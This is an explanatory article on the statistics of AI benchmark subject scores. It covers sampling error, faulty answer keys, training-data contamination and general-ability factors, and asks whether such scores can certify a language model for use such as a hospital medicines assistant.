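# Can benchmark accuracy by subject certify an AI model's reliability in use?

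## What is a per-subject accuracy profile, and what does certification ask for?

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each question or task, together with its scoring rule, is called an item. Developers run a language model (a system such as ChatGPT or Claude that replies to text with text) through the collection and publish the share of items it gets right. Broad benchmarks group their items by subject, so a single run gives an overall score and a separate score for each subject, such as anatomy, physics or law. The subject scores make up the model's per-subject accuracy profile, or profile for short. Buyers, developers and regulators sometimes read a profile like a candidate's exam transcript, and take a high score in medicine or law as evidence that they can rely on the model in that field. Whether a profile supports that conclusion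 depends on how people produce it and what "rely on" means.

### How MMLU produces a profile

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the best-known broad benchmark. MMLU has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from Elementary Mathematics to Professional Law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The test set has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 in each subject. Most of the rest are for tuning, and five per subject serve as worked examples.

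In the original procedure, the prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved examples, poses a new question and ends with the word "Answer:". The researchers then compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and count the most probable letter as its choice. The model can't decline to answer or earn partial credit. Accuracy in a subject is the number of correct choices divided by the number of questions, and blind guessing gets about 25%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Business Ethics* shows the results for one subject as a grid of 116 models by 100 questions, with a 1 for each correct choice and a 0 for each wrong one. The best score in that grid is 76%, which means the model's row contains 76 ones.

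The last step is to average the subject scores. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted MMLU's average by the number of questions, so large subjects count for more. The testing company Vals AI takes a plain mean of the subject scores for a later version of the benchmark. Both methods can hide a low score in one subject. A subject with 100 questions makes up 0.7% of MMLU's test, so if a model's accuracy in it fell from 90% to 40%, the weighted average would drop by less than 0.4 points.

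Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the breadth and granularity of the subjects made the test "ideal for identifying a model's blind spots", and they found many. The largest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored 43.9% overall and 69% in US Foreign Policy, but only 26% in College Chemistry, which is no better than guessing. It did better at College Medicine (47.4%) than at Elementary Mathematics (29.9%), though students learn elementary mathematics first. Its confidence also differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects. Epoch AI's *MMLU*, a reference page on the benchmark, still recommends using the subject scores to see a model's strengths and weaknesses.

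A per-subject profile is better at revealing weaknesses than at ruling them out. A score of 26% in chemistry is strong evidence that the model lacks something a chemist needs, but a score of 95% is evidence only that one set of questions revealed few gaps. People understandably read more into a high score, since Hendrycks and colleagues compared the test with human exams. They noted that 100 questions is more than most exams for people contain, and they estimated expert-level accuracy at 89.8%, using figures such as the roughly 87% that a test-taker at the 95th percentile gets on the US medical licensing exams. But a doctor's licence also requires years of supervised work, which has no equivalent in a multiple-choice test.

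Scores also depend on how the model is prompted. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang reran a range of models on all 57 subjects with standardized prompts and got scores that differed from the published ones by up to 5 percentage points. They also noted that Google had reported 90.04% for Gemini Ultra with an elaborate prompting method, against 83.7% with the usual five examples. A profile therefore describes a model combined with a prompting method, and a hospital or law firm that prompts the model differently is, strictly speaking, using a different system.

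### Harder successors and current scores

Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU by early 2025, and several groups had begun to build harder tests that still cover many subjects. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) merged the 57 subjects into 14 and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. They tested eight small models on the old questions, removed the 5,886 that more than four of the models got right, and added harder problems from other sources. The best model at the time, GPT-4o, scored 79.2% in psychology and 51.0% in law. *SuperGPQA* (2025), from the research group M-A-P, divides its questions more finely, into 285 graduate-level subfields with at least 50 questions each, including neglected ones in agriculture and light industry. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked specialists around the world for 2,500 questions across dozens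 of subjects and rejected any that leading models could already answer.

Two of these four benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that the top models score so high, and so close together, that the test no longer separates them. The leaderboard CodeSOTA listed MMLU as saturated in early 2026. Vals AI has stopped running MMLU-Pro on new models, so its *MMLU Pro* page is now an archive. Frontier models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, replaced that exam in October with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same makers. The available figure for SuperGPQA is weaker evidence. It comes from an undated LLM Stats leaderboard on which the top three models are all Alibaba's, so the strongest models from other developers may well score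 higher.

| Benchmark | Items | Subjects | Leading score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,908 | 57 | 92.4% (GPT-5.2, February 2026) | CodeSOTA |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 14 | 92.38% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) | Vals AI |
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | 285 | 71.6% (Qwen3.6 Plus, undated) | LLM Stats |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | half reasoning, half knowledge | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) | Artificial Analysis |

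Claude Fable 5.1 has the top score on MMLU-Pro, 92.38%, but gets 60% on HLE-Diamond. Neither number is the model's accuracy "in academic subjects", because the designers of both tests picked questions partly for being hard for models, and the scores depend on how hard they made the tests. Faulty questions also account for some of the shortfall. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists repaired or removed faulty items from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on it rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

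Frontier models' accuracy profiles are still uneven, though less so than GPT-3's. On HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on reasoning questions, but 58% and 50%, respectively, on knowledge questions. An average across both types would hide the knowledge scores from a buyer who mainly needs facts.

### Accuracy and reliability

Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of test items that a model answered correctly. Reliability is an engineering term for how a system will perform in the future. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) follows the American National Standards Institute in defining it as the probability that software runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. For a system that people consult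 now and then, a number of requests, which engineers call demands, can replace the period of time.

Under this definition, reliability depends on the stated environment. The same software can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another, because the two groups ask it for different things. Engineers describe this difference with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands that a system meets in use. An operational profile describes users' requests, whereas an accuracy profile describes the model's test results. Deployed domain is a wider term that covers the field, the users, the kinds of request and the working conditions.

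Suppose a hospital gives its nurses, doctors and pharmacists an assistant that answers typed questions about medicines, including the usual dose, whether two drugs interact, and what to change when a patient's kidneys are failing. A member of staff reads each answer and decides whether to act on it. The assistant does not prescribe anything. Its underlying model scores 95% on the clinical subjects of a broad benchmark, and staff ask the assistant about 200 questions on an ordinary day.

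If we generously assume that the 95% carries over to the wards unchanged, the assistant gives about ten wrong answers in a day's 200 questions. If errors are also independent and each answer is correct with probability *p*, the probability of *n* correct answers in a row is *pⁿ*. At 95% accuracy, that is 36% for 20 questions and about 1 in 28,500 for the day's 200. Even a model that was right 99.9% of the time would have only an 82% chance of getting through the day without a wrong answer. An accuracy figure that looks excellent can therefore mean very poor reliability, even if the figure holds on the wards.

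The assumption of independence is fragile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because in a long conversation an early mistake can affect later answers. The method therefore doesn't cover a nurse who asks three follow-up questions about the same patient in one conversation.

There is some direct evidence that repetition affects real models in this way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 prompts that people find easy, written in families of four close variants. The five best models succeeded on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but when they had to succeed on every variant in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Four independent attempts at 97% would all succeed about 89% of the time, so repetition alone accounts for most of the drop. The result doesn't transfer directly to the hospital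 assistant, which works with text, because 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception.

### From a profile to a certificate

Certification is a formal statement that a particular product meets stated requirements for a stated use, made by a body that takes responsibility for the statement. A certifier needs to know which version of the product it is reviewing, who will use it and for what, under which conditions, how often it may fail, and how much harm a failure can do. A profile identifies the model and gives its results on a test, but does not include the rest of this information.

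Benchmark makers mostly claim less than certification would require. Phan and colleagues say a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' methodology for its index, cautions that the index "may not apply directly to every use case". *SuperGPQA* makes a stronger claim, tying its minimum of 50 questions per subfield to real-world professional use, though its items, like the others, are multiple-choice questions.

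Certifying the hospital assistant based on its 95% requires a series of inferences. The benchmark run establishes only the starting point, and each later step needs a premise that the run did not test. If any step fails, the profile does not justify the certificate, even if the assistant happens to be good enough.

1. **These items.** The model answered 95% of the clinical items correctly. This is a record of what happened, and the main doubts about it concern the prompting method and the answer key, which in MMLU contains some errors.

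2. **Similar items.** The model would also answer about 95% of other questions of the same kind. This expected figure is its generalized accuracy. The step requires that the items are a fair sample of such questions, that there are enough of them, and that the model did not memorize them in training.

3. **Untested subjects.** The model does well on topics that the benchmark left out. None of MMLU's 57 subjects is pharmacy, and drug treatment appears only as one topic within Professional Medicine. So the hospital has to assume that strength in neighbouring subjects extends to the one it cares about.

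4. **Users' actual demands.** The model does as well on what staff really type as on what exam writers compose. A nurse's question comes without four options to choose from. It may include a ward abbreviation, or leave out the patient's weight, and then the right response is to ask for it. The mix will differ too: a few common drugs may account for most of the questions.

5. **Repeated service without failure.** The model gives good answers day after day, to different people and in different wordings, often enough to meet a stated target. Here the hospital also has to decide what counts as a failure. An answer that gives the right dose but omits a vital warning would pass most answer keys.

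6. **Acceptable harm.** The failures that remain are ones the hospital can tolerate. As Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out, reliability and safety can come apart: a system may fail often and harmlessly, or rarely and catastrophically. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, so a wrong brand name and a tenfold overdose each cost the model one item.

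## How precisely does a score measure accuracy within one subject?

The hospital infers from the model's 95% score on the benchmark's clinical items that it will answer about 95% of similar items correctly. That inference can be wrong because of chance, mistakes in the answer key, or test questions that the model saw in training. A longer test reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of the other two.

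### Sampling error

Suppose a subject has 100 questions and the model gets 95 right. Another 100 questions from the same sources would probably give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics of this problem for language models. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The quantity of interest is the model's average over that population, and the standard error describes how far an observed score typically lands from it. For items with only right and wrong answers, the standard error is

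√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

where *a* is the observed accuracy and *n* is the number of items. For 95 correct out of 100, this gives √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

Miller's 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 91% to 99%. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this method fails on small tests. They simulated 80,000 tests with known true accuracy, and with 100 items the "95%" intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The method also fails near 100%, where current models tend to score. If a model answers every question correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

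Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still works well near 0% and 100%. For a score of 95 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from roughly 89% to 98%. At the hospital's 200 questions a day, 89% accuracy would mean about 22 wrong answers a day, and 98% would mean about four. Even a score of 100 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 96%. Supporting a much stronger claim would require far more tests without a failure.

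The error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. The table applies the formulas to an observed accuracy of about 95%.

| Items | Example in MMLU | Standard error | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | College Chemistry | 2.2 points | 89% to 98% |
| 265 | Clinical Knowledge | 1.3 points | 92% to 97% |
| 1,534 | Professional Law | 0.6 points | 94% to 96% |
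| about 14,000 | All 57 subjects | 0.2 points | 94.6% to 95.3% |

The overall average is much more precise than the subject scores, though a buyer interested in one field mostly needs the score for that subject. Dividing a benchmark more finely makes each score less precise. The smallest subfields of SuperGPQA have about 50 items, and a model that scores 72% in one of them has a standard error of more than 6 points.

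All of these figures are calculated as if the questions were independent, but often they aren't. Several may share a passage or come from the same chapter, so a model that gets one wrong is more likely to miss the others. Miller recommends computing the standard error from groups of related questions. This tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for MMLU's subjects, but shared sources are common there. Most of its virology questions, for example, appear to come from a single textbook.

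Differences between models are also easy to overinterpret. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models on four sets of medical questions. The best four had overlapping 95% intervals on every set, including one with 1,273 questions. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two models are equal. Miller recommends comparing them question by question, because models tend to miss the same questions and this comparison cancels out the shared difficulty. But small samples are still weak evidence for close comparisons. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, checked whether small subsets of benchmarks ranked pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmarks. To get the order of similar models right at least 80% of the time, they often needed as many as 250 items, which is more than many MMLU subjects have.

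### Reading 57 scores at once

A profile draws attention to its highest and lowest scores, which are the ones chance affects most. If a model's true accuracy were exactly 95% in all 57 subjects, each with 100 independent items, it would make five errors per subject on average, but some subjects would have two and others nine. The lowest observed score would most likely be 90% or 89%, and the highest 99%. A reader could easily mistake these differences, which are due entirely to chance, for strengths and weaknesses.

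Larger gaps are harder to attribute to chance. In this imaginary case, a score of 86% or less would appear somewhere in the profile only about 3% of the time, so a real score that low would deserve investigation. GPT-3's scores of 26% in College Chemistry and 69% in US Foreign Policy were much too far apart for chance to explain. Today's leading models have flatter MMLU profiles, so chance accounts for a larger share of the variation in their scores.

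A company that deploys a model in the subject where it scored best should expect somewhat worse results on new questions. The subject ranked first partly because the model was strong in it and partly because the test questions happened to suit the model, and that luck won't carry over to new questions. A hospital that chose medicine before looking at the scores avoids this selection bias, but its score still has ordinary sampling error.

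### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a more complete treatment, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It is based on the difference between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of items, and generalized accuracy, which also covers similar items.

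Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have nearly the same estimated value but very different uncertainty. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so uncertainty comes only from the model, which may answer the same question differently on different runs. Running the test enough times can make this uncertainty arbitrarily small. Generalized accuracy has a second source of uncertainty, which is which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these components prediction noise and data noise, and points out that rerunning a fixed set of questions cannot reduce the data noise. Intervals for generalized accuracy are therefore wider. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

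Miller had already shown how much reruns can help. If a model answers each question *K* times, the variance of its average score (the square of the standard error) is

(*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*

where *B* is the variation in the model's success rate between questions and *W* is the average variation between its answers to the same question. In Miller's example, success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Answering every question twice then cuts the variance by a third, and four answers cut it by half. Even an unlimited number can't cut it by more than two thirds, because *B* stays where it is.

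Keller and colleagues also recommend a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a type of regression that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, with *p* as the probability of a correct answer,

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

The analyst assumes that the questions' difficulties follow a common distribution, such as a bell curve, and estimates its spread from the results. This yields each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty, as well as an accuracy.

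NIST applied the method to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual relative of MMLU). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on the method's added assumptions. If question difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution, the intervals may be too narrow, though the method offers some ways to check this.

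The by-products may matter more to a reader of subject scores than the narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than the physics and biology questions. A model's lower score in chemistry than in physics may therefore reflect harder questions, and doesn't by itself show that the model is weaker in chemistry. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

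NIST also compared two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. Penguins in a Table consists of word problems about small tables of data, and Formal Fallacies tests whether a model can tell if an argument is logically valid. The models answered each Penguins question more consistently from run to run than each Formal Fallacies question, but their success varied more from one Penguins question to another. In the extreme case, a model averaging 83% could fail the same 17 questions out of 100 every time, or it could have a 17% chance of failing each question on each run. If the failures were stable, a hospital could in principle find the topics the model gets wrong and warn its staff, but if they were random, the model can still get a question wrong on the ward that it got right in testing.

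### Faulty questions and answer keys

All of the calculations so far take the answer key as correct. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions in each of the 57 subjects, looking for unclear questions or options, wrong keys, and questions with no correct option or more than one. They estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty. The rate varied enormously by subject:

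| MMLU subject | Faulty questions per 100 checked |
|---|---|
| Virology | 57 |
| Logical Fallacies | 26 |
| College Chemistry | 25 |
| Professional Law | 18 |
| College Medicine | 4 |
| Clinical Knowledge | 1 |
| Professional Medicine | 1 |
| Medical Genetics | 0 |

In virology, 33 of the 57 faults were wrong answer keys. When Gema and colleagues kept only the sound virology questions, the score of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, rose from 57% to 93%, so its apparent weakness in virology was mostly due to faults in the test. The model also rose from 16th place to a tie for first, and Gema and colleagues present such changes as evidence that faults distort rankings. The change in rank is weaker evidence than the change in score, because the ten models they compared had corrected scores between 86% and 93% on just 43 questions, where one standard error is about 4 points.

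The hospital's clinical subjects appear to have far fewer faulty questions, though a sample of 100 can't rule out a true fault rate of several percent. Faults also matter more as models improve. If 1% of the questions have wrong answer keys and a model scores 95%, those questions could account for a fifth of its apparent errors. The leading MMLU score of 92.4% is already close to the 93.5% that a flawless candidate would get if marked wrong on every faulty question.

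The 6.49% figure dates from 2024, but no newer estimate seems to have replaced it. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on an Arabic-language model, still cites it. The Jais developers also audited their own benchmarks, including a version of MMLU in Arabic dialects, from which they removed 935 of 15,675 items (6.0%). They reviewed only questions that at least one strong model had missed, so a wrong answer key could survive if every strong model agreed with it. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that benchmark builders copy labels from earlier benchmarks without correcting the mistakes. Land looked for suspicious items with a statistical method closely related to NIST's mixed model. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest, so this kind of audit can take little effort and be fairly accurate.

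Newer and harder tests need the same scrutiny. *HLE-Verified* (2026) systematically revises Humanity's Last Exam and sorts defects by whether they are in the question, the answer or the worked solution. Automatic grading is another source of error when answers are free text or formulas. Sous reports an audit of 152 cases from three physics benchmarks drawn from public sources. Experts attributed the error to the benchmark or its grader in 148 cases and to the model in four.

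### Test questions in the training data

A faulty answer key usually lowers a good model's score, while leaked questions tend to raise it. Developers train language models on web text, and if that text includes a test's questions and answers, the model may recall an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Researchers call this contamination. It can distort a model's profile of scores across subjects, because some subjects' questions circulate online more widely than others'.

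In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of web text and searched it for benchmark questions. They counted a question as contaminated if at least 80% of its 50-character fragments appeared in a corpus. In one widely used training corpus, 27.7% of sampled MMLU questions and 16.2% of MMLU-Pro questions were contaminated. Most of the contaminated questions across the benchmarks they studied appeared together with their answers. The rate depends heavily on the corpus searched, and for MMLU it was only 9.0% in a single web crawl from early 2025. They found no trace of Humanity's Last Exam, but that benchmark was published in 2025, so the result is weak evidence about models trained since.

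There is little evidence on how exposure to test questions varies by subject. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for nine questions from each MMLU subject. They found matches for 13.8% overall, but for six of the nine in philosophy and five of the nine in anatomy. If every subject had the average rate, there would be only about a 2% chance of any subject reaching six out of nine, so exposure probably differs between subjects. But nine questions are far too few to estimate the rate for any one subject. The Wilson interval for philosophy, for example, runs from 35% to 88%. Reddy M and Karmakar also report that contamination raises accuracy by 3 to 5 points, but they calculated these gains from an assumed formula rather than measuring them.

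Exposure to test questions doesn't always raise scores. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, found 29.1% of MMLU's test questions in web data, but the models they tested did not do consistently better on those questions. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers found a boost in only one of MMLU's subject groups, the humanities, and it was larger for their biggest model than for their smallest. This is direct evidence that the effect is uneven, although the boost raised the biggest model's overall MMLU score by less than a point. For Llama 3, they could not get a good estimate of the gain because too much of MMLU overlapped with the training data (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

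Nananukul and Kejriwal made the most recent measurement, in medicine. They showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best two models succeeded on about a quarter of the questions, which suggests they had seen many of them before. Across the twelve models in this part of the study, accuracy was on average 7.4 points higher on questions a model could reconstruct. If memory explains all of that difference, a model that can reconstruct a quarter of a test's questions gets a total score about 2 points too high.

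That figure could be too high or too low. Memory may explain less of the gap, because easy questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct, and a distinctive set of choices can let a model reconstruct a question it has never seen. But a model may also have seen questions that it fails to reconstruct, which would make the inflation larger. Depending on the model, 56% to 71% of all questions were ones it answered correctly but could not reconstruct, so recall of familiar questions probably doesn't account for most of a medical score.

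Keeping the questions secret is a cleaner way to prevent leaks. In July 2026, NIST launched a testing programme that runs models on datasets their developers can't see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions like those Gema and colleagues found in MMLU.

### What the corrected score estimates

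Suppose the hospital's 95% comes from MMLU's 265 Clinical Knowledge questions. Sampling error alone gives an interval of 92% to 97%. Wrong answer keys might have lowered the score by one percentage point, and contamination might have raised it by two. The choice of prompt, which Mai and Liang examined, adds error that more questions won't reduce. If the hospital keeps the benchmark's prompting method, it might reasonably expect accuracy between 90% and 97% on new questions.

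The estimate applies only to fresh questions of the same kind. Miller's calculation assumes that the items were drawn at random from a larger population, but MMLU's student collectors didn't choose them that way. At best, the population is the other free online questions they might have gathered. For MMLU-Pro, it is the questions that would have passed its filter against easy ones. Better statistics, an error-free answer key and secret questions all improve the estimate of accuracy on items like the benchmark's own, but they provide no estimate for pharmacy or for questions that nurses write themselves.

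## Does strength across many subjects show competence outside them?

MMLU has no pharmacy subject, so the hospital has no score for the field it cares about most. The hospital might expect a model that does well in nearly all of MMLU's 57 subjects to do well in pharmacy too. Whether that expectation is sound depends on why scores in different subjects correlate, and on how much the hospital needs to know about the model's ability in pharmacy.

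### The argument from breadth

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. When Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, the median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was almost as high for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

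People's test scores show a similar pattern. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence contributes to performance on all of them. Researchers often use principal component analysis to check how much of the variation in scores one ability could explain. The method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between test-takers, called the first component. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this component typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

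For language models the share is often higher. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation in the models' scores on standard benchmarks, and the first three captured about 97%. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, the researchers also accurately predicted from these components how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps.

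Newer studies also attribute most of the variation in models' benchmark scores to one factor. The share is 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models on ten benchmarks, and 79.4% in *One Capability or Many* (2026), which uses a recent set of frontier models. Both studies compared their results with random data and found only one factor larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

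If so few abilities lie behind so many scores, we should be able to predict scores that nobody has measured. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that a large table of models and benchmarks is "effectively rank-2", meaning that two numbers per model and two per benchmark reproduce most of it. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tested the idea on MMLU's subjects. Given a model's scores in some subjects, its method predicted the others with much less error than guessing each subject's average. This is the strongest support for the hospital's inference, because pharmacy looks like another subject whose score could be predicted from the rest.

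The method was less accurate on mixed collections of benchmarks. On one collection, even with 15 known scores per model, its error was roughly three quarters as large as the error from guessing the average. So a model's profile probably predicts its score on multiple-choice pharmacy questions much better than its performance on a different kind of task.

### What the common factor might be

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that a common factor in the scores often reflects model size rather than a common ability, since larger models tend to do better at everything. When Kearns separated size from ability, the resulting estimates predicted held-out tests better than Ruan and colleagues' method did.

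Release dates have a similar effect. Epoch AI's comparison includes models from 2019 and from 2025, and almost any test will rank those the same way. A hospital chooses between models released a few months apart, for which the correlations may be weaker. Krakauer split the models by period and found that the first component's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. This drop is hardly evidence of growing specialization, because the last period contains only four models. With four models and four benchmarks, even unrelated scores would give a first component of about 60%. The 79.4% in *One Capability or Many* is better evidence, and it suggests that frontier models still share a strong common factor.

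The number of factors also depends on the method. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracts eight skills instead of one, and reports that model size matters little for seven of them. But it specified eight factors and then applied a rotation that tends to spread the variation among them, so the result doesn't contradict the studies that found one factor.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters a lot to the hospital, because in the contingent world a model is good at pharmacy only if its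 developer worked on pharmacy.

Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world. Besides the general component, which captured about half the variation in its data, it found a small second component, which it named "Claudiness". Models that scored high on it, mostly versions of Anthropic's Claude, were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This is consistent with Anthropic having concentrated on agentic coding, though the component was only borderline significant.

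Subjects also differ in how closely they follow the common factor. According to *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), most subjects cluster around this factor, but college and high-school mathematics and physics, abstract algebra, and moral scenarios stand apart. Pharmacy might belong in the cluster because it relies mostly on knowledge, but calculating a dose takes arithmetic.

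These analyses also detect only differences between models. The ADeLe Team, a group of evaluation researchers, points out that an ability all models of a generation have, or all lack, explains none of the variation between them and so never appears as a factor. If every current model failed to ask for a patient's weight when a nurse left it out, the analysis would miss this, however many models and subjects it included.

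### Ranking and absolute level

Suppose that one general ability really does explain nearly everything. A simple model of the scores is then

*score* = *a* + *b* × *g* + *e*

where *g* is the model's general ability, *a* is the subject's base level, *b* is how strongly ability matters in that subject, and *e* is whatever is left over. High correlations mean that *e* is small. They provide no information about *a*, which can be high in one subject and low in another.

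Here are four imaginary models in two fields:

| Model | Clinical knowledge | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 65% |
| B | 91% | 61% |
| C | 86% | 56% |
| D | 80% | 50% |

The models rank in the same order in both fields, their accuracies in the two have a correlation of exactly 1, and a single component explains all of the variation. But every model's accuracy is 30 points lower in pharmacy. The hospital would be right to choose model A, and it would get wrong answers to about 70 of its 200 daily questions instead of the ten it expected. Principal component analysis can't detect the gap because it first subtracts each subject's average.

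Gaps of this size occur between real benchmarks, as with Claude Fable 5.1's scores on MMLU-Pro and HLE-Diamond. Rankings carry over more easily than scores, and EconEvals, which tests models on economic work, finds similar rankings across work activities. A buyer can use a ranking to choose which model to try first, but still has to find out whether that model is good enough.

Epoch AI's index has the same limitation. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and converts it into an expected score using a separate curve for each benchmark, fitted to the results of models that have taken that benchmark. The methods for filling in missing scores also need results from other models in the same column. If someone had already tested a dozen models on pharmacy questions, the hospital could estimate a thirteenth model's score with little effort. With no results at all, it has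 no data for estimating *a* or *b*.

Even with such results, the estimate may be too rough. If the common factor explains 80% of the variance in a subject's scores, the remaining 20% has a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45, times the original. Where models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, predictions would typically miss by 4 or 5 points. Such predictions can separate a strong model from a weak one, but their typical error is about as large as the assistant's assumed error rate of 5%.

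*One Capability or Many* found a dominant common factor, but it also reports that structural and predictive tests of validity disagree about economic benchmarks. So how scores vary together doesn't settle what they can predict.

### Subgroups hidden inside a good score

The hospital could avoid part of this problem by testing the model on pharmacy questions. But a good average in the right subject can still hide a group of cases that the model handles badly. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

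Their most striking example is a system that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the system gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The system's overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated, rather than on the untreated patients who were in danger.

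In a second example, a system found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that errors on such subgroups could do disproportionate harm, because serious diseases are usually rarer than mild ones, so missing them has little effect on the average.

The same arithmetic applies to the hospital's assistant. Suppose that 5% of the clinical questions concern patients with kidney failure, and the model gets 40% of those right and 98% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 95%. In a test of 265 questions it would make about 13 errors, about eight of them on kidney failure. Someone who read the wrong answers would probably notice this concentration, but a published profile contains only the 95%.

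Researchers can look for weak subgroups by labelling them in advance, reading the errors, or having software group similar cases, but none of these methods finds them all. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that the standard practice of comparing recorded categories of patients misses failures with unrecorded causes, such as subtle properties of the image.

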